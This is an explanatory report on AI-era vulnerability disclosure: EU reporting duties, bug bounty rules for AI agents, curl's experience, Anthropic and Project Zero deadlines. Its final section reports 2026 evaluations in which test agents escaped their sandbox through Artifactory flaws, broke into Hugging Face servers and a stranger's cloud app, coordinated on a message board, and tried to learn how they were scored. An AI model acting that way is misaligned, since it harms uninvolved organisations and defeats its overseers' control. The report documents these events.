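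If the contractor calls first, the company can choose whether to report, but reporting is safer. The early warning is short, and under Article 17 reporting does not by itself increase anyone's liability. The company could be fined if it stays silent and a regulator later adopts the wider reading.

#### Who must report

Only the Dutch company has a duty under Article 14, because the laboratory was a user and neither the contractor nor the AI developer made the billing system. The contractor knows most about what happened, but the Act does not require it to tell the manufacturer, the volunteers or a CSIRT, though laws on AI incidents may separately require a report of the intrusion. If the laboratory never notices and the contractor tells no one, the company has nothing to report.

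Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw or incident to a CSIRT or ENISA. If an outsider reports an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. The Act sets no equally explicit duty for other flaws, so the meaning of "malicious actor" could also affect whether the Dutch company hears about the problem. The contractor should therefore call the company directly. A voluntary report also gives no immunity from prosecution, because the Act leaves criminal investigations unaffected.

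#### When the stranger is a software maker

The rules on severe incidents do not require a malicious actor to be involved. The manufacturer must state in the early warning whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that some reportable incidents involve neither.

The Act defines severe incidents broadly enough that the laboratory break-in might qualify, because it affected the billing system's ability to protect sensitive data. But the preamble describes them as incidents that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product. On that narrower view, a break-in at one customer would not count.

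The result is much clearer if the agent enters the Dutch company's own update server. Anyone who controlled that server could send malicious code to every customer, and the Act covers incidents "capable of" leading to that. The company would have to report the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, even if the agent changed nothing and the contractor apologised.

### The case for telling the state, and the risk

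With compulsory reporting, a national security team can see that the same group is attacking three different products in hospitals across two countries, even if each manufacturer sees only attacks on its own products. The team can then warn other hospitals to disconnect a device before a patch exists. Compulsory reporting also applies to companies that would prefer to keep an attack quiet until they have a fix, or permanently. Coordinated disclosure does little to prevent this secrecy, because it depends on an outside finder who is willing to publish.

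The main objection to these laws is that the state ends up with a collection of unpatched flaws. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes the European platform as a constantly updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses and an extraordinary target for attackers. An intruder could learn about flaws in hundreds of products at once. The government holding the reports might also want to use the flaws itself.

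This objection is much stronger against the Chinese rules. They require companies to report flaws that attackers may not have found yet, and intelligence officers appear to have access to those reports. They also create an odd incentive for vendors that test with AI, because the more thoroughly a company searches its own code, the more unpatched flaws it has to report.

Flaws that must be reported under the European law are already known to at least one attacker, so keeping them from the authorities protects users less than it would if no attacker knew of them. The early reports need only contain general information, not a working exploit. But a skilled attacker can learn where to look from even a general description. Nothing in Articles 14 to 17 expressly prevents a national team from sharing a report with its own country's intelligence service, and an explicit ban would hinder defenders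 very little.

In exceptional circumstances, the Act lets the first team to receive a report delay passing it on, for example while the manufacturer finishes a patch. In rarer cases, even ENISA gets only a summary until the danger has passed. These delays make a leak less likely but also leave hospitals in other countries without a warning while attackers are using the flaw.

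## Bug bounty rules for AI agents

A bug bounty programme is an open invitation to test an organisation's systems. The organisation publishes a scope and a set of rules, usually adds a safe harbor for people who follow them, and pays for valid reports. Unlike the hospital's permission, which covers one contractor for one weekend, a bounty programme admits anyone who accepts its terms for as long as it stays open. Many organisations run theirs on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives and sorts the reports.

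### Permission with conditions

A programme can stop paying rewards and still permit research. CodeAI has paused payments but still takes reports by email and offers a safe harbor for research that follows its policy. Many programmes never pay. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a survey by the maker of an AI hacking tool, found that about half of 590 HackerOne programmes offered no money.

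Breaking a programme's rule can end the permission to test, but the legal effect depends on the rule. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* limit testing to the systems a programme lists as targets. If an agent follows a link from a listed server to an unlisted one, it has no permission to test the second. Sending requests too quickly to a listed server may, after *Van Buren*, be only a breach of contract, but the company could still sue over it because its promise not to sue covers only people who followed the rules.

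HackerOne does not guarantee the permission a researcher receives to test a system. In its terms for researchers, HackerOne (2026) disclaims any part in the contract between a researcher and the organisation running a programme, though it offers mediation in disputes between them. Its general terms, which apply to everyone, cap its liability to a researcher at $1,000 (HackerOne, 2024).

### XBOW on HackerOne

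The startup XBOW builds an AI agent that looks for security flaws. *Welcome, Hackbots*, by Prins, quotes the company as saying it reached 11th place in HackerOne's US ranking with 65 reports. It reached first place in 2025. XBOW puts its total at nearly 1,060 reports. Programmes had by then fixed 130 and accepted another 303, together about 41% of the total, though some of the rest may still have been awaiting a decision. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a lower figure of 285 vulnerabilities, presumably from an earlier date or a narrower count.

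XBOW describes the findings as fully automated, but people still made the decisions that matter most for permission. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person chooses the target, gives the agent a web address and perhaps login details, and validates the findings at the end. HackerOne required this validation. XBOW also used conventional code, rather than relying on a language model, to test whether a reported flaw was real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW and teaches at NYU, credits XBOW's success to that code.

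### curl stops paying

Most people who used AI on bounty programmes in 2025 took less care. One of the worst-affected projects was curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and servers. It had paid bounties through HackerOne since April 2019. In a May 2025 post reproduced in Willison (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project had yet to receive one valid report made with AI help. He announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent it machine-made junk.

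Neither measure worked for long. According to LWN, Stenberg said that people admitted to using AI in the first three or four reports and then stopped. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January, as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project briefly moved its reports to GitHub, which did not suit it. In *curl security reporting moves back to Hackerone*, Stenberg (2026) announced its return to Hackerone on 25 February, still without rewards.

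By April 2026, the junk reports had gone. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that about 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all involved AI. In late October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted about ten new reports a day.

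Better models arrived at about the time the payments ended, and they probably explain much of the decline in junk reports. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

Bounty payments may still attract the weakest reports. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google had already warned in March about reports of invented or trivial flaws.

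### What the rules now allow

HackerOne uses the term "hackbot" for an AI agent that looks for flaws. Its *Code of Conduct* encourages researchers to use AI, but hackbots "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner". Prins's earlier version of that rule ended with the word "yet". Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* has required manual review of AI-assisted reports since at least November 2025. Individual companies add their own terms, and the table includes two that run programmes on HackerOne.

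| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Anthropic | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and traffic | Each programme's limits apply; no excessive traffic | Each programme's rules apply | No tools that generate substantial traffic; every request must carry the researcher's handle | Welcomes AI and scanners, within the programme's scope |
| Check before submission | A human expert must confirm the flaw | A person must review and validate the report | The researcher must validate it and supply a working proof | The same, with demonstrated impact |
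| Declaring AI use | No general duty; companies must identify themselves | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Duplicates | A company may not resubmit through another account | No placeholder reports to claim a flaw first | Pays only the first report it can reproduce | No AI-specific rule |
| Who answers for the agent | Its operator | The researcher | The researcher, under HackerOne's rules | The researcher |

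Both platforms hold people responsible for what their AI agents do. HackerOne tells operators that they "are responsible for their Hackbots", while Bugcrowd holds researchers "fully accountable for the behavior of GenAI tools". A company on HackerOne is also responsible for everything done through its account. These clauses determine who loses an account or a reward, but not who is criminally liable or who must compensate a third party.

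HackerOne requires a human to check a finding before reporting it, but that check may come long after the agent attacked the system, too late to prevent damage such as a crashed booking site. HackerOne's code of conduct also forbids disruptive testing, using unapproved login details and taking more data than necessary to show a flaw's impact. To enforce these limits, someone has to build them into the agent or watch it while it runs.

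HackerOne's penalties also give operators a stronger incentive to send good reports than to test safely. By default, an operator who sends worthless reports on a large scale gets a final warning, then a twelve-month ban, then a permanent ban. An operator who tests unsafely is permanently banned only at the sixth offence. It is odd to penalize wasting a company's time more severely than disrupting its service, although HackerOne can be harsher in a serious case.

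An agent's operator must also check the programme's own policy. pwnkit classified 131 of the 590 HackerOne programmes as banning automation, 198 as discouraging or restricting it, 259 as not mentioning it, and only two as explicitly allowing it. These figures are rough because pwnkit classified the policies by matching words in them. It warns against assuming consent when a policy doesn't mention automation. That is sensible for heavy scanning, but HackerOne's general encouragement of AI suggests that operators shouldn't assume a ban either.

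pwnkit also believes that companies must label reports their agents generate. HackerOne's terms require companies to identify themselves, but not to label individual reports. Given how quickly curl's reporters stopped admitting to AI use, a labelling rule probably wouldn't achieve much.

### A bounty programme as an evaluation ground

AI developers have reason to want their agents on these platforms, which offer thousands of live targets whose owners have invited testing. Prins told operators they could demonstrate their agents in a "real-world benchmark setting". XBOW (2025) called HackerOne its "live-fire range", released each new capability there and used the feedback to reduce false positives. It also collected records of its agent's work to improve its models.

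Platforms have since become less welcoming. In March 2026 Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It attributed some of the growth to security firms that appeared to be submitting thin reports from multiple accounts and using its verdicts to train AI systems. This breaks Bugcrowd's terms, and the company announced permanent bans for such accounts.

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have applied to companies since 11 May. A contractor that tests a developer's model on the platform must disclose that it is acting for someone else. Unless HackerOne or the programme allows it, a company may not copy, mine or "analyze" material obtained through the platform, including to train or improve a model. Read literally, that would stop an evaluator from working out how many of its agent's reports programmes accepted. A court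 might read it more narrowly, but an evaluator should get written permission first. (HackerOne's general terms let HackerOne itself train AI on confidential information from both customers and researchers.)

The same terms forbid companies from putting non-public information from the platform, such as login details, into third-party AI tools without permission. This might be a problem for a contractor running a developer's model, though perhaps not for the developer running it on its own servers.

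Some individual programmes are stricter. Anthropic presumes good faith only if a researcher tests for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting a vulnerability. A rival that tested Anthropic's systems to measure its own agent's abilities would have a second purpose, even if it reported every flaw the agent found.

An AI developer can therefore enter its agent in a bounty programme that permits automation, but it has no general right to use the programme for its own evaluations. Because testers must stop once they have shown a flaw's impact, a bounty run can also show only whether an agent can break in, not whether it could complete the full attack that many companies' safety thresholds describe. In an agreement with a single system owner, like the university's in the ARTEMIS study, the evaluator could negotiate both the limits of the test and the use of the results.

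#### Publishing the results

The content of a report submitted through HackerOne is confidential. A researcher needs the programme's explicit approval to publish details, even if the programme rejected the report or has already fixed the flaw. Nobody may reveal that a private programme exists. A company also needs written approval to publicise its participation in any programme. Bugcrowd also forbids publishing any finding without the customer's permission, including duplicates and out-of-scope findings. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but wants to confirm the timing in writing.

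An evaluator that finds a flaw through a bug bounty program gives up the threat to publish that Project Zero relies on. HackerOne punishes uncoordinated disclosure with a final warning and then a permanent ban. The evaluator might also be barred from showing its findings to a government institute such as AISI. HackerOne's code of conduct allows legally protected disclosures to agencies, but a voluntary briefing might not qualify.

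Totals are easier to publish than individual findings, because HackerOne's general terms do not treat anonymous, aggregated statistics as confidential. The restriction on analysing platform material could still affect a company. Even if it does not, readers could not check the reports behind a published success rate. Detailed examples would come only from organisations that agreed to publication, which may not be the ones with the most embarrassing flaws.

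### Fees, thresholds, bans and AI triage

Stenberg wrote in 2025 that he would charge people for wasting curl's time if he could. An entry fee would make bulk submission expensive, and a programme could refund the fee for valid reports. But someone who found a serious flaw by chance would also have to pay, and might find it easier to tell nobody. Neither HackerOne nor Bugcrowd included a fee in the changes it announced in 2026.

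Reputation thresholds have a similar drawback. The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, began requiring a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a researcher's past reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that since 19 February newcomers without a score have been unable to report through the platform and must contact the security team on Slack instead. The requirement probably stops many worthless reports, but it also makes it harder for first-time reporters to report real flaws.

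Bans work better if people can't return under another name. HackerOne now requires identity verification before anyone submits to a paid programme. Bugcrowd requires it after ten invalid reports, and may suspend an account for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports from unchecked automation. GitHub has kept its programme open but gives merchandise instead of money for minor findings. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the programme's later split into a public scheme and a private one.

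AI triage, in which agents sort incoming reports, lets a program keep accepting reports from newcomers. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that costs about $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, it would have disagreed with people on roughly 200 of those reports. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the disagreements involve real flaws that the agent would have dismissed, which the 85% figure doesn't measure.

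HackerOne uses agents only for clear-cut cases, such as spam and duplicates, which make up close to half its volume. Lee reports that the agents are at least as accurate as humans on those cases, and that a person reviews any automatic closure a researcher comments on. Reports in the third quarter of 2026 were up 130% on a year earlier, but the proportion of useful ones was improving. HackerOne sells this service and gave no figure for that proportion, though the improvement is consistent with curl's experience.

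Filtering out junk reports does little for a project whose reports are mostly accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects advice to disregard AI-made reports, because ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed. Part of the remaining problem is that some reported flaws are minor. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that models combine options in ways no real application would and then report the result as a vulnerability.

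Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high-severity and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but curl's maintainers were close to exhaustion. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the project has given up the private stage of coordinated disclosure for most reports.

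## AI-scale discovery and the shorter deadlines of 2026

AI developers also use their own models to look for software flaws, which they usually report straight to the vendor or maintainer. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) generally rules out taking part in bug bounty programmes. Anthropic has its own policy. Both are voluntary, and OpenAI's expressly creates no contract or rights, so a maintainer who feels badly treated probably can't sue.

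### How OpenAI and Anthropic report flaws

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) introduced the company's disclosure policy after its systems had found zero-days in other people's software. The policy covers flaws in open-source and commercial products, including ones that staff notice in products OpenAI uses. A security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI reports it privately to the vendor or maintainer. OpenAI usually publishes only if the vendor or maintainer agrees.

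OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. It can still publish without the vendor's consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if nobody responds, if the vendor has been slow or seems unlikely to act, or if it considers publication essential to the public interest. It can also inform bodies such as CISA. These exceptions put little pressure on a vendor that keeps responding and promising a patch.

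Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines, which the company shortened in November 2026. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels reports that began with AI, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch. If they disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view.

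Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where the company is authorized to test it, so its wording would not cover a flaw that an agent came across in a commercial product during an unplanned intrusion. OpenAI's policy has no such limit.

### Project Glasswing and its confidentiality terms

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. *Expanding Project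 Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June.

A partner that finds a flaw in software that others also use may be the only one able to warn them. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Congressman Gottheimer objected that a non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from giving such warnings. He wrote that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to alert smaller hospitals that rely on similar systems.

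Anthropic replied that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. As Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, the company said partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would target them. The two accounts are compatible, since a clause that protects one company's unpatched flaws can also stop another company from passing on a warning. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Each partner decides whether to share, so the smaller hospital still depends on the larger one choosing to warn it.

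### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source projects, including more than 1,000 by May. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
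| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged real, or 94.2% |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 through the review process and 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix |

The 94.2% applies only to the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the other 31,590 candidates may be confirmed at a lower rate. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the affected code.

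The outside firms don't check direct reports, sometimes because a maintainer has asked for unchecked findings, so these reports may include false alarms. According to Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Mythos reported five flaws in curl, of which the project confirmed one. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Five findings in one heavily examined program are too few to contradict the 94.2%, but they show that a maintainer may judge a finding differently from a firm Anthropic has hired.

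About 4,100 of the confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers through the review process. Some are probably duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. A disclosure deadline does not protect users affected by these flaws, because it starts only when the maintainer receives a report.

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, its count missed some fixes that came without a public advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. By November the first reason explained much less. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that early group, about 60%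 of the group would have had no known fix more than five months later. (Some may since have turned out to be duplicates.)

The dashboard also doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

### What the ledger can prove

Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 hashes, which lets outsiders check some of its claims without learning about unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. Anthropic calculates each hash from a document containing a finding's description, severity ratings and reproduction steps, and posts only the hash. When it later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one posted earlier.

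A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the document since it posted the hash. That would help settle a dispute about whether Anthropic rewrote a finding after seeing someone else's report. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that the maintainer received a report, or that the date beside the entry is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Most candidates have no entry to check.

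The ledger also makes it easier to notice when Anthropic misses a deadline. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication as of 9 June, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Garrity called the next 30 days "the real test".

Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August, when it listed 202 fixed flaws while the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Another 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

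Garrity also doubted Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weak because a withdrawal can mean only that someone edited a finding's details, which gives it a new hash and a new entry, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The complaint about deadlines is better supported. In November Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws were still past the 90-day limit, without giving a number, and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before publication.

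That extra time may have protected some users, but it weakens the threat of publication that makes a deadline effective. Anthropic failed to keep its earlier deadline and is now setting a much shorter one.

### The November 2026 changes

On 13 November, Project Zero replaced "90+30" with a simpler rule. It will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, with no grace period or added time for installing the patch. Silvanovich announced that the period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

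Part of the reason is administrative. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. A set date lets both sides automate the process.

The new rule is stricter in some cases, but it gives vendors that fix a flaw within 30 days more time before disclosure. A flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50 under "90+30", but will stay private until day 60 under the 60-day rule. If the vendor finishes on day 59, there will be only one day between the fix and disclosure.

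Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others. The new deadlines apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also try to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It will negotiate a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix within the new deadlines, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard.

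The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline, because an attacker is just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. That is a reasonable point about the chance of discovery, but severity still affects how much harm an attacker can do with the flaw, and a maintainer with fifty reports needs to know which to fix first. The disagreement matters less for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with substantial impact, than for Anthropic, whose much wider search turns up many lesser ones.

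### A critical flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI each report a critical flaw to a different vendor on 1 March 2027. The table shows when details would become public.

| What happens | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch on 21 March | 30 April | Some details may follow the patch; full details generally on 20 April | No set date; usually when the vendor agrees |
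| The vendor is making progress but has no patch by the deadline | 30 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension | No set date |
| The vendor never answers | 30 April | 31 March, after an approach to a coordinator from 16 March | Whenever OpenAI judges further contact futile |
| Attackers are already using the flaw on 1 March | 8 March | 8 March, or 15 March with an extension | No set date, but OpenAI may publish without consent |

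A vendor can ask Project Zero to publish earlier but can't normally get an extension. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, and reserves them for cases where delay would help prevent very widespread harm. Anthropic may grant 14 extra days, but only if the vendor asks.

Anthropic's entry for a patched flaw is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic aims to share details after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but also to hold back full technical details for 30 days after the patch. Garrity complained in June that the same two rules in the earlier version contradicted each other. They are consistent if Anthropic means to publish a short notice first and the full details later, and a vendor would be wise to ask whether it does.

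Under Anthropic's old policy, the vendor in the second row would have had until 30 May, or 13 June with an extension. A vendor that takes six weeks to test a patch for hospital equipment would now miss even the extended April date, so it should start negotiating on the day the report arrives.

### Rediscovery and exploits built from patches

Anthropic's main reason for its shorter deadlines is the risk that someone else will rediscover the same flaw. A 90-day embargo, in which only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, made sense when a second finder was unlikely. The company now believes that if one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure.

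Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He said that duplicate reports, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, quoted by Bagnall (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, had also seen independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo.

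These accounts suggest that rediscovery is now much faster than Ablon and Bogart's median rediscovery rate of 0.87% over 90 days, but they don't provide a new rate. The Linux kernel is among the most closely searched programs, and many of its reporters use the same tools. In a little-used library, years may pass before a second person finds the same vulnerability. As in the older studies, the duplicates come from people who reported what they found, not from attackers.

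CyberScoop reports that Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which was in line with the rate for all flaws. The Next Web adds that exploitation had not risen with discovery, even though Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier. But the best flaw-finding models were not in use for all six months, and a count of known attacks leaves out undetected ones. The figures are a good reason to doubt that disaster is imminent, but weaker evidence that a flaw can stay private for 90 days.

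Capable attackers could already work out a flaw from its fix. Silvanovich thinks models have made this so fast that vendors should plan as if an exploit appears as soon as the patch does. She concludes that keeping quiet after a patch protects users very little and gives them a false sense of secrecy.

This supports publishing soon after a patch, but not before one. If anything, it makes a missed deadline more dangerous, because an attacker who can build an exploit from a patch could presumably build one at least as easily from a detailed report. The case for giving vendors less time to patch therefore depends on how likely others are to rediscover the flaw and on whether the deadline makes vendors work faster.

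Some companies have responded to fast exploits by sharing findings privately. OpenUK, a British open-source body, describes the argument that prompt publication now favours attackers. It warns that open-source security will depend on subscriptions and membership schemes. One such scheme is Athena, which the software company Chainguard launched in June 2026 with members including Cisco and JPMorganChase. Members submit undisclosed flaws, many of them found through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and choose who may see them and how long they stay private. This gives members time to prepare before a flaw becomes public, which a clinic outside the group does not get.

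### What maintainers can absorb

Shorter deadlines help users only if someone can write the patch in time. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The same update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, which would fit easily within a 30-day deadline, but that average did not yet include any flaw that takes three months.

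Vendors also told Project Zero that a very short deadline could make companies even more likely to fix its reports ahead of more dangerous flaws, and that companies that can't meet the deadline at all may stop trying. Silvanovich accepted these concerns as reasons to shorten the deadline in steps. The steps give a large company time to hire people and improve its release process, but a volunteer project may have no plans to do either. The Atlantic Council argues that finding and disclosing flaws while ignoring a project's ability to respond is likely to fail.

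AI can write some of the patches, and Anthropic includes one where it can. The developer Jeffrey Walton warns in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that projects relying on AI for this work need very good tests, since people will check less of it. Jeremy Stanley, whose message Walton was answering, worried that AI services might train on private discussions of an unfixed flaw and reveal it to other users. He thought developers shouldn't use AI to write patches during an embargo. That would rule out much of the help that is supposed to make a 30-day deadline achievable.

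Not all maintainers want longer embargoes. Stanley was tempted to drop them for flaws found with AI, assuming others could easily find the same ones. The Linux kernel project largely dropped them for such flaws in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* describes new documentation that requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" on the private list, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the flaw. Public reports at least let other people see that a flaw is already known.

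For projects like these, the number of reports is a bigger problem than the length of the embargo. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace for reports should help, but any flaw it holds back to keep to that pace remains unfixed, and no deadline applies to it. If someone else is as likely to find the flaw as Anthropic believes, that wait carries the same risk as a slow patch.

Anthropic has also begun sending findings faster to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans projects that join. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not state which deadline these findings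 follow. The exception could be large, since by November 63% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had gone directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check. Similar reports in 2027 will fall outside the 30-day and 45-day limits if Anthropic's own staff haven't reviewed them either.

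## The 2026 assessments that entered real systems

In 2026, agents under test acted against real people and organisations that had never agreed to a test, although a model can find a flaw in a program without touching anyone else's computer. The evaluators' own investigations are the fullest source on what they had permitted, what the agents did and what harm followed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

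ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a given flaw into a working exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it with an unreleased research model and with GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose hacking filters OpenAI had switched off. Each agent could attack one program set up as its target and could install ordinary software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that each agent was instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

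From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. There they found login credentials for users of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered another private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

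Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to launch later steps. They stored files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Through 19 July, agents in separate runs attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator control of part of it. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI says one of the main reasons for the attack was to look up answers online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them.

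Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

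Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one whose written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another agent hesitated for the same reason, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as authorization. Only Hugging Face could have authorized the attack. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

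#### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop.

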